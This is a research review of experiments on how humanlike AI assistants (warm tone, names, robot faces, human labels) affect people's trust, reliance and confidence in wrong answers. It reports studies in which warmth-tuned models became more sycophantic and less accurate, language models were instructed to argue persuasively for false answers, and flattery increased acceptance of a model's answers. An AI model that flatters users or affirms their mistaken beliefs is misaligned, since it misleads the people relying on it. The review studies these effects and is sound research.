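In the first of two experiments, 1,100 people talked to a standard version of the chatbot. About 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well it understood their perspective, and 23% mentioned how quickly it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. People may not notice or report everything that influences them, but their answers suggest that an assistant can seem human without having a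 face or claiming to have feelings.

The second experiment randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied two bundles of cues:

- **Design:** a human name and emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed, compared with a robot emoji and fast, neutral, uniform replies.
- **Sociability:** warmth, empathy, friendly questions and a style that adapted to the user, compared with a factual and task-oriented tone.

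People rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale with both bundles than with neither. Their ratings of its competence and intelligence did not change significantly. They also wrote more, possibly because the humanlike chatbot did too.

The researchers measured trust through behaviour as well as ratings. In an economic game with real rewards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (p = 0.969), and further tests ruled out all but a small difference.

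That is good evidence against a general effect on this kind of trust. But deciding whether a partner will treat you fairly with entrusted points is different from deciding, as an analyst must, whether a report is right. The conversations included no planned wrong advice and no task that people could get wrong. The researchers also barred the chatbot from claiming a body or emotions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of such claims.

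The effects differed between countries, which the averages do not show. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend and report trusting it. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but little sociability had the opposite effects. However, each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five of those comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. These differences are a good reason for an agency to test a design on its own staff, but they do not establish how Brazilian or Japanese analysts would react.

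### Claims of feeling and friendship

Some assistants go further and tell users that they have feelings or a bond with them. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot displayed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming to have emotions, a body or a personal relationship with the user. The rest were for comparison, including a neutral version and one in which the chatbot said it was an AI.

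The researchers then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, to rate the chatbots. On average, companionship behaviours made people like the chatbots less and trust their abilities less. In the larger study, these behaviours even made the chatbots seem less humanlike. The effects were stronger among women and older people.

The raters in Anthis and colleagues' study were reading somebody else's conversation, though, and a term of endearment may seem stranger to an onlooker than to the person receiving it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarises a meta-analysis of human and AI advice, distinguishes bystanders who judge advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. Anthis and colleagues studied only bystanders, so their results concern first impressions and not reliance.

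### A name and a photograph for a hiring tool

Sánchez Olszewski tested how an AI's appearance affects people's behaviour. About 750 online participants acted as recruiters and decided which candidates to interview. They saw each candidate's grades and work experience, and an AI's estimate of the candidate's chance of success. One group received the estimates from "Maya", an AI presented with a woman's photograph and the pronoun "she". Another received them from "ZAX-D2", with a picture of a robot, and a third from an unnamed "AI" with no picture.

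The experiment also varied how the estimates were framed. Some participants read that a candidate had an 80% probability of success, some read that the same candidate had a 20% probability of failure, and a third group saw both figures. Framing had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI, perhaps because they had other information about the candidates.

| Change in agreement, compared with the unnamed AI | Everyone | Passed both attention checks |
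|---|---|---|
| Maya | −1.9 points (p = 0.18) | −4.0 points (p = 0.039) |
| ZAX-D2 | −2.3 points (p = 0.11) | −3.6 points (p = 0.072) |

Among the attentive participants, Maya's human identity lowered agreement, contrary to what Sánchez Olszewski had expected. But the robot lowered it nearly as much, so the humanlike presentation was probably not the cause. A name and picture of any kind may have distracted people or seemed out of place beside a probability.

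The result is also fragile. About half of the participants failed at least one attention check, and excluding them left fewer than 130 people in each group. Only one of Sánchez Olszewski's 12 comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level. The underlying model was right 83% of the time, but the analysis did not separate its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones, so the fall in agreement could mean that people caught more errors or that they rejected more good advice.

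Another experiment, with about 260 people, tested three advisers (a human, a humanlike AI and a plain AI), each with advice focused on pursuing gains and with advice focused on avoiding losses. People made a decision, received advice and decided again. The type of adviser did not significantly affect how much faster the second decision was than the first, and the times for the two AI versions were almost identical. Decision speed is also a measure of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether people took the advice or whether the advice was right.

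### A warm tone and the decision to check

A better test of overreliance would include wrong advice and record whether people check it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did both. Their 199 online participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question it further, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

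Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and the other half used a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers produced the warm answers by changing the tone of the neutral ones, so the facts and sources stayed nearly the same.

Their statistical models imply roughly the following rates of agreement for an average participant on an average question.

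| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when it was right | 75% | 85% | 0.057 |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 35% | 53% | 0.030 |
| Difference | 40 points | 32 points | |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot, whether its answer was right or wrong, although the evidence is slightly weaker for right answers. This is the pattern to expect from a cue that makes people more accepting without helping them judge the answers. The difference in agreement between right and wrong answers was smaller with the warm chatbot, which suggests that people were slightly worse at telling them apart, but Yazan and colleagues did not test that change directly.

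Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong, although it increased agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers. Both results are possible because each question had four options, and many participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. In that situation, a warm tone affects which mistake a person makes more than whether they make one. This might still matter to a team of analysts, because comparing colleagues' answers will not reveal a mistake they all share.

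Warmth also did not significantly change how often people opened other sources or questioned the chatbot. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 looked something up on websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. If warmth increases reliance, it may do so by affecting how people weigh what they have read rather than by stopping them from looking things up. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on checking.

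Two features of the study may have hidden some of the effect of warmth. Participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.8 compared with 5.7 for the warm one. The researchers also adjusted their results for trust in chatbots, which they measured after the task. If the warm chatbot had raised that trust, the adjustment would have removed part of its effect. However, of the five tests of warmth's effect on agreement and accuracy, only the one for wrong answers passed the 5% threshold, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

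### The same advice under a human or an AI label

People still know that a humanlike assistant is a machine, whereas labelling advice as human changes who they think is advising them. Pearson, Dror and colleagues tested the effect of this label alone in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026). Some of the researchers work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but the 295 participants were members of the public recruited online.

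Participants looked at 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half AI-generated, and decided which were real. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were correct. The researchers had written all of them, but told one group that the predictions came from humans and the other that they came from AI.

| | "Human" guidance | "AI" guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right guidance (out of 40) | 30.2 | 30.5 |
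| Followed wrong guidance (out of 40) | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 66% |

In this task, labeling guidance as coming from a machine rather than a person did not significantly change how much of it people followed in total or how accurate they were.

Pearson and colleagues also conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because they followed it more when it was right. Their comparison group casts doubt on this. People who had judged such faces in an earlier study were 67% accurate. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would still agree with 67% of its right predictions and 33% of its wrong ones. Participants who received guidance agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore raised agreement with right predictions by about 9 points and with wrong ones by about 10, with no sign that participants could tell the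 two apart. Their overall accuracy was 66%, no better than the earlier group's.

Participants' descriptions of their own behaviour were unreliable too. Those who said they always used the guidance followed it for only about 50 of the 80 faces.

In an exploratory analysis, people whose guidance was labelled as AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones if they had more favourable attitudes to AI. The researchers found no such link in the group whose guidance was labelled as human. But they did not randomise attitudes, and finding a significant link in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ.

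These results provide little evidence about how names, voices or warmth affect trust and reliance, because both groups saw the same bare prediction. But they weaken one argument for humanlike design, that people will treat an assistant's advice differently if it seems to come from a person.

### When warmth changes the answers

All these experiments treat presentation as something designers add to an answer. But a language model often produces tone and content through the same process, so making it warmer can also change what it tells the user.

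*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-4o. The researchers took real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies, a process called fine-tuning, and asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

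| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |

The first row includes errors on plain factual questions, where the user gave no opinion for the model to agree with. The third row matters more to analysts, who may seldom tell an assistant that they feel sad but often mention their working hypothesis. If that hypothesis is mistaken, a warm model is more likely to confirm it, which adds to language models' general tendency to agree with users.

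Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. Both results suggest that the warm style, not the extra training, caused the warm models' errors.

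Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale and fine-tuned three models on the conversations with the original replies, leaving the tone unchanged. On the three question sets used in both papers, which cover general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on warm ones. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between everyday chat and factual test questions.

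Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of warmth. Cold replies are also shorter and more direct, which could itself make a model more accurate. In Shi and colleagues' data, the original replies may have differed from the warm ones in quality as well as tone. Shi and colleagues also used different models and a training set almost ten times as large. The safest conclusion is that fine-tuning a model for a friendlier style can make it less accurate, but researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from friendliness.

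Shi and colleagues found much smaller losses when they trained models on examples that resembled the test questions. However, warm models still did worse on a test of honesty, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

| Honesty score | Original model | Always warm | Tone chosen for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
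| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

When the researchers matched tone to task, they used warm replies for emotional support, direct ones for logic and mathematics, and firm ones where a user might want agreement. All three models scored higher on honesty with this mixture than with constant warmth. But the exact figures may be unreliable, because honesty scores moved erratically in the earlier training on chat, where warm replies raised Qwen's score by 34 points.

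An organisation that writes instructions for a model without training it faces a similar risk. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that instructions to be warm also increased errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training. When Shi and colleagues gave such an instruction to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama's score in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score in medical reasoning. A change that looks cosmetic therefore calls for a new test of accuracy on the tasks the analysts do.

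The effects of a humanlike presentation on the assistant's answers and on the reader could add up. The table assumes that a neutral assistant is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. It combines the 7.4-point rise in errors from Ibrahim and colleagues with the agreement rates implied by Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 20 | 35% | 7.0 |
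| Warm tone, same answers | 20 | 53% | 10.6 |
| More errors, neutral tone | 27.4 | 35% | 9.6 |
| Warm tone and more errors | 27.4 | 53% | 14.5 |

In this example, the number of accepted errors doubles, although neither change alone raises it by much more than half. The calculation is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different models, questions and methods. The experiments above did not measure the combined effect, because Yazan and colleagues kept the answers fixed to isolate the reader's response, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without human readers.

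### Why the results conflict

Humanlike cues raised trust in the car and the diabetes app, left it unchanged in the cross-national game, and lowered it in the simulated conversations. These results differ partly because the studies compared different things.

| Experiment | What varied | Outcome | Right and wrong advice scored separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, competence, empathy | Ratings | No |
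| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, emoji, style, sociability | Ratings, message length, points entrusted | No |
| Anthis and colleagues | Validation, claimed feelings and relationships | Ratings by onlookers | No |
| Sánchez Olszewski | Name and picture, framing | Agreement | No |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm wording | Agreement, accuracy, checking | Yes |
| Pearson and colleagues | "Human" or "AI" label | Agreement, accuracy | Yes |

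Only the experiment by Yazan and colleagues both tested a humanlike cue and separately counted how often participants accepted wrong advice. There is therefore much less evidence that such cues cause overreliance than the number of studies suggests.

The baseline for judging humanlike design has also changed. The older diabetes app was compared with a picture of gears, but a modern chatbot writes fluent, polite sentences even before anyone adds a name or a face. Most people in the cross-national study already found the standard version humanlike. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by about half a point, but raising it from medium to maximal added almost nothing. A study may therefore find a large effect if it compares a friendly assistant with a deliberately curt one, but little effect if it only makes a friendly assistant warmer.

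It may also matter whether a cue suits the task. People are used to taking health advice from doctors, so a doctor's picture fits a diabetes app and suggests relevant expertise. Maya's photograph suggested no expertise in recruitment, and her advice came as a percentage. The title "regional specialist" might therefore affect an intelligence analyst's reliance more than a smiling face would, because it suggests competence. For the same reason, it would be the riskier cue if the model had no special knowledge of the region.

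## Do humanlike systems make people more confident in wrong judgements?

In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants agreed with more of a chatbot's wrong answers when it had a warm tone. Agreeing with an answer is different from being sure of it, which matters to analysts because their reports state how confident they are in each judgement. A commander may be less inclined to ask for more evidence before acting if the report expresses high confidence.

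It is easy to confuse three claims about AI and confidence, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Groups to compare | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice raises confidence in wrong answers | People with and without advice, or the same people before and after it | Confidence in wrong answers |
| Humanlike cues raise acceptance of wrong advice | People who get the same advice from a humanlike and a plain system | Share of wrong advice accepted |
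| Humanlike cues raise confidence in wrong answers | People who get the same advice from a humanlike and a plain system | Confidence in wrong answers |

If people become more confident in a wrong judgement after talking to a friendly robot, the robot's advice alone may be the cause. Only a comparison with a plainer system can show whether the friendliness contributed.

### A robot that gave random advice

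*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that bear on all three claims. In the first, 135 university students completed 12 rounds of a simulated drone operation. In each round they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the students identified the missing symbol and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

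A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed. The student answered again, gave a new confidence rating and decided whether to fire a missile. The students never learned whether their answers were right.

The robot had an expressive face, made gestures and commented on the student's choices. It also told students that it could make mistakes. It could not analyse the photographs, and a script made it agree in half the rounds and disagree in the other half, whatever the right answer was. Its influence did not differ significantly between students who had the robot in the room and those who saw a life-sized projection.

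Students reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, 53.8% of their final answers were right.

With two possible answers, 53.8% is close to guessing, but the students were not following the robot blindly. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, their accuracy would have been

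(72.1% × 41.7%) + (27.9% × 58.3%) ≈ 46%

The first part of the sum is the right answers they would have kept, and the second is the wrong answers they would have corrected by chance. Their actual accuracy was more than seven points higher, so they still had some ability to choose which answers to change. The figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Both calculations assume that first answers were equally accurate whether the robot then agreed or disagreed, which is likely, because its disagreement was random.

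The judgement the students still showed must have come from their own memory, since the robot's advice contained no information, but their memory was not enough to protect them from bad advice. Most of their first answers were right, so most of the robot's objections were wrong, and about two thirds of the switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### False reassurance and doubtful switching

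The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults and three versions of the robot. Across all versions, confidence changed in much the same way as in the first experiment.

| What happened | Change in confidence, students | Change in confidence, online adults |
|---|---|---|
| The robot agreed and the person kept the answer | +16.0 points | +16.1 points |
| The robot disagreed and the person kept the answer | −9.5 points | −8.4 points |
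| The robot disagreed and the person switched | −0.5 points | +4.0 points |

The first row shows how random advice can strengthen a mistake. About 28% of the students' first answers were wrong. Because the robot's advice was random, a student who had misremembered a symbol had an even chance of being told the answer was right.

Holbrook and colleagues do not report the 16-point rise separately for right and wrong answers. In their statistical model, though, confidence over all rounds rose slightly more after wrong first answers than after right ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in both experiments. People had been less sure of their wrong answers, so their confidence had more room to rise.

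The last row shows a different problem, because students who switched followed bad advice without feeling sure of it. Their average confidence was 48.9 before the robot disagreed and 48.4 afterwards. They also acted on the advice, and in 61.9% of the disagreements their decision about the missile went against their own first identification of the target.

Analysts can therefore rely too much on an AI without being overconfident. A supervisor who reviewed only the judgements analysts felt sure about would miss many of the errors they had taken from an AI. But if analysts reported their doubts, readers would at least have a warning.

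### Film questions and "I don't know"

Holbrook's participants had to choose between two answers. Analysts can also say that they don't know, and wrong AI advice may make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

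In the four experiments that did not ask about confidence, unpaid participants without AI declined to answer 32% to 44% of the questions, while those with AI declined 1% to 6%. Having to ask for the AI's answer rather than seeing it automatically made little difference.

In the other experiment, 812 people reported how confident they were after each answer. Half of them earned 10 cents for every right answer and lost 10 cents for every wrong one.

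| Group | Right answers | Declined to answer | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 10% | 1% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 33% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 17% | 2% | 73.5 |

People with AI were nearly twice as confident as those without it when they were paid, and about two and a half times as confident when they were not. If we read the confidence ratings as probabilities, unpaid people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, with 30% confidence and 28% accuracy, while those with AI were overconfident by 66 percentage points.

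These averages mix right and wrong answers, but they still show that people with AI were more confident in their wrong answers. Unpaid participants with AI gave wrong answers in 89% of their responses. Even if they rated their confidence at 100 in all their other responses, their average confidence in wrong answers must have been at least 73. For the group without AI, that average could have been at most 54, even if they rated their confidence at 0 for every right answer and every "I don't know".

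The two groups' wrong answers are not quite comparable, because people with AI attempted questions that they would otherwise have left blank. But it is also harmful for people to give a confident wrong answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. In an intelligence assessment, such an answer hides a gap in knowledge that the agency could otherwise have tried to fill by collecting more information.

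The participants' trust was understandable, because several stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tested were often right about the same films. A person used to good answers from AI had little reason to expect six bad ones. The experiments show what happens when a system fails on an unusual kind of question, so they don't show how confident people are in everyday use.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right, and also found that using it raised confidence even when it was wrong. In *"Can You Tell Me?"* (2026), a search experiment, people who saw an AI-written overview were less likely to answer health questions correctly than those who saw ten ordinary links, but about equally confident. The overview group was therefore more overconfident, even though the overview did not raise confidence.

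### Assistants that were consistently wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people eventually notice that an assistant keeps making mistakes. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered those five again.

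Over the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time in some groups and for the wrong one every time in others. On the fifth and last question, it disagreed with the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer.

| Experiment and feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
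|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: least confident answers, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: least confident answers, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: most confident right answers, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: most confident right answers, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When participants were not told the right answer after each conversation, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly reduce their reliance on the assistant. Even when they were told, 61% followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times if they felt unsure about the question.

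In the second experiment, participants estimated that the consistently wrong assistant made more incorrect statements than the consistently right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both about equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject a single claim without feeling sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

In the first experiment, average confidence in the answer to the last question also rose, from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Part of the rise in confidence was probably inevitable, because the researchers had picked the question each person had felt least sure about, and an unusually low rating tends to be higher the next time.

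The researchers also measured how far participants' confidence moved towards the assistant's answer. They used a scale from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the assistant's answer) and halved the distance moved. Someone who went from 20% confident in the other answer to 80% confident in the assistant's therefore moved 50 points. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer, participants moved 49 points towards it on average. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI advice raises confidence in wrong answers, though only 24 people were in that group.

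Analysts who forecast political events are closer to the groups without feedback, whereas malware analysts may learn the right answer within hours. Malware analysts may therefore adjust their reliance to an assistant's real quality, even if political forecasters using the same assistant do not.

The assistants were probably more persuasive than usual because the researchers had instructed the models to persuade and allowed them to state falsehoods. Participants also earned nothing for right answers, and they were students in every experiment where the assistant was consistently wrong.

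### More confident after checking

Analysts can also defend themselves by looking things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers time to do this. Each person answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave a probability for each answer. They gave new probabilities after seeing the answer and reasoning of a GPT-4 model from 2023, and final ones after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

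Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. After about 16 hours of research each, they were right about 74% of the time, roughly the same as the model alone.

Half the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve accuracy. Experts judged that when the model was wrong, only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

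The participants' explanations show that many checked the AI's answer poorly, treating a lack of contrary evidence as support for it. One participant wrote that nothing in the research had specifically disputed the answer, so the AI had to be correct.

Finding no evidence against an answer should count for more when the search was more likely to find an error. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and, when it is right, a search finds nothing against its answer 90% of the time.

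| Chance that the search misses an error | Chance the model is right if nothing turns up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 75% |

A layperson who spends 20 minutes looking into surgery or evidence law is probably closer to the last two rows, so finding nothing should change their confidence very little.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, but a rational person would also become surer of some wrong answers. If the model is usually right and a search finds no errors, a modest rise in confidence is justified, even when the model happens to be wrong. The experiment also had no group that did the research before seeing the model's answer, so it cannot show how much that answer distorted the search. It does show that people can become more confident in a wrong answer after sincerely trying to check it.

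### Do humanlike cues win acceptance for wrong advice?

These studies all got their results without a humanlike presentation. The film experiments used a button that fetched a short answer, and the freelancers read prepared text. Holbrook and colleagues tested whether humanlike cues have an additional effect by assigning each of the 423 adults in their second experiment one of three robots.

| Version | Appearance and behaviour | People | Reversals when it disagreed |
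|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive humanoid | Human shape and face, spoken replies to each choice | 146 | 67.9% |
| Interactive machine | A device with cameras, the same voice and replies | 139 | 68.9% |
| Plain machine | The same device, with a spoken introduction and then text only | 138 | 65.1% |

The interactive versions produced 3 to 4 more reversals per 100 disagreements than the plain one. Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but their test also includes the very rare reversals after the robot agreed. A simple comparison of the 67.9% and 65.1% reversal rates, based on roughly 850 disagreements per version, gives a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain that difference.

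The humanoid's face and body had no visible benefit, because the device with the same voice did at least as well. If anything made the interactive robots more persuasive, it was probably the way they talked. But both robots also repeated their disagreement in words after people had chosen, which may have made people less resistant in later rounds.

The comparison was a weak test of humanlikeness because people saw little difference in how humanlike the robots were. On a five-point scale, they rated the humanoid 2.61 and the plain machine 2.30. They rated all three robots as highly intelligent, and those who rated them as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. Perceived competence seems to have mattered more than resemblance to a person, as with the chatbots in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment.

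Reversals also reduced accuracy more in this second experiment, from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robot disagreed. If people had reversed their answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 45%, so these averages suggest that people were worse than chance at choosing which answers to give up. Yet in the researchers' statistical model, people were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones. The published figures are not enough to explain this conflict, so the first experiment provides clearer evidence that people could still tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent.

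Jones and colleagues compared a conversation with a hint that only named an answer as correct. Participants adopted the assistant's wrong answer in 42% of cases after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Conversation is humanlike, but these conversations also contained arguments, calculations and replies to objections, so the 25-percentage-point difference is the combined effect of all of these.

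Their last experiment, in which some of the advisers were real people, offers a better clue. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with a language model and 65% of those with a human. The instructions referred only to "an advisor", so participants had to guess which kind they had. Those with a human adviser guessed no better than chance, and their guesses made no significant difference to how often they were persuaded on the last question (51% if they thought the adviser was an AI and 47% if they thought it was human). Believing that an adviser is human does not seem to be what makes people accept its advice.

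Flattery, another humanlike cue, may have a stronger effect. The odds that a participant adopted a language model's answer were about two and a half times as high when the model's opening message flattered them. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, though, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed agreeable.

Some humanlike language has the opposite effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. "I'm not sure" sounds more human than a percentage, but it also signals that the answer may be wrong, so the content of a humanlike phrase may matter more than how human it sounds.

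Some evidence, mostly Yazan and colleagues' result for warmth, suggests that humanlike cues make people more likely to accept wrong advice. The evidence does not show that a face, a voice and a friendly tone have the same effect.

### Do humanlike cues raise confidence in wrong answers?

Two experiments have come close to testing this by varying how humanlike an AI was and measuring people's confidence before and after its advice. Neither found that humanlike cues made people more confident, but they did not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

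The first experiment, by Holbrook and colleagues, used three robots. When the robot disagreed and people switched to its answer, their confidence rose less with the humanoid (2.6 points) than with the plain machine (6.8 points). About two thirds of those switches led to wrong answers, so most of this added confidence was in mistakes. When the robot agreed, the gain in confidence did not differ significantly between these two robots.

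People who rejected the humanoid's advice did lose more confidence than those who rejected the plain machine's advice (10.6 points compared with 7.1). Because most of the robot's objections were wrong, many of these people became less sure of a right answer. A humanlike adviser might therefore weaken confidence in right answers without strengthening confidence in wrong ones, and a study that measured only overconfidence would miss this.

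In the second experiment, part of *More Isn't Always Better*, participants made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices, with advice from three AIs. For 88 participants, the AIs had photographs, names and a conversational tone. The researchers compared these participants with 89 earlier ones who saw the same kind of advice in a standard format. The humanlike presentation had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance.

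Confidence rose after advice from both humanlike and standard advisers, and by similar amounts where the published figures allow a comparison. In the dating task, it rose by 0.19 points with humanlike advisers and 0.13 with standard ones, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers recruited the group with humanlike advisers separately, so differences between the participants in the two groups could have hidden a small effect or created the appearance of one.

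Whether the three AIs agreed mattered more than how they looked. In the income task with the standard format, confidence rose by about half a point when all three gave the same prediction and fell by 0.2 points when one gave a different one. People kept 21% of their right answers when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when only two were. Assistants built on the same model could often agree even when they are wrong.

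How certain an AI sounds may also matter more than its appearance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone. A humanlike assistant that says "I'm absolutely sure" could therefore raise people's confidence because it claims to be certain, and a plain display reading "99%" might do the same.

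There is therefore almost no evidence that humanlike cues themselves make people more confident in wrong answers. The claim could still be true. Holbrook's robots seemed almost equally humanlike, the panels of AIs gave only short explanations, and neither experiment involved the long, personal conversations that people now have with assistants.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would ask participants to answer each question twice, before and after seeing advice, and to state their confidence as a probability each time. Each participant would get advice from either a humanlike or a plain system, and both systems would give wrong advice equally often. The advice would sometimes agree with the participant's first answer and sometimes disagree.

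| First answer | AI's answer | What a humanlike and a plain version would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Whether humanlike endorsement makes people surer of a mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Whether humanlike cues talk more people out of right answers |
| Wrong | Right | Whether humanlike cues help people accept a correction |
| Right | The same right answer | Whether humanlike cues also raise confidence where it is deserved |

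The first row is the cleanest test of confidence in wrong answers. People almost never change their answer when an AI agrees with them, so the people holding the same wrong answers would be comparable across the two versions. If their confidence rose by 20 points with the humanlike version and 15 with the plain one, the humanlike cues would account for the 5-point difference. A similar difference in the last row would mean that the cues make people surer of their answers, right or wrong.

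Cases where the AI disagrees are harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people have the right answer, a plain system gives them wrong advice, and 20 of them switch to the wrong answer and are 80% sure of it. With a humanlike system, the same 20 switch with the same confidence, and another 20 switch but are only 55% sure. Average confidence in wrong answers falls from 80% to 67.5%, although twice as many people are wrong and none of the original 20 has become less sure. To avoid this problem, researchers can average the probability that all 100 people give to the wrong answer. If everyone who keeps the right answer is 70% sure of it, that average rises from 40% to 45%.

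The two versions would need to present the same facts with the same degree of certainty. Warmth, a voice and a face would each need to be tested in a separate group. Blanchard and colleagues list a partial precedent, in which researchers gave people a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones. The researchers varied the chatbot's politeness and measured how well people told the answers apart and how readily they accepted them.

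Asking people to rate their confidence may change their behaviour. In the film experiments, participants without AI who had to rate their confidence declined to answer only 17% of the questions, about half the rate in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing and dropped it from later experiments. A new experiment could test this by leaving out the first rating for a random part of the sample.

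The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If the standard deviation of people's average change in confidence is 10 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two versions would require about 175 people per version. Recruiting that many people is feasible online but difficult with working analysts.

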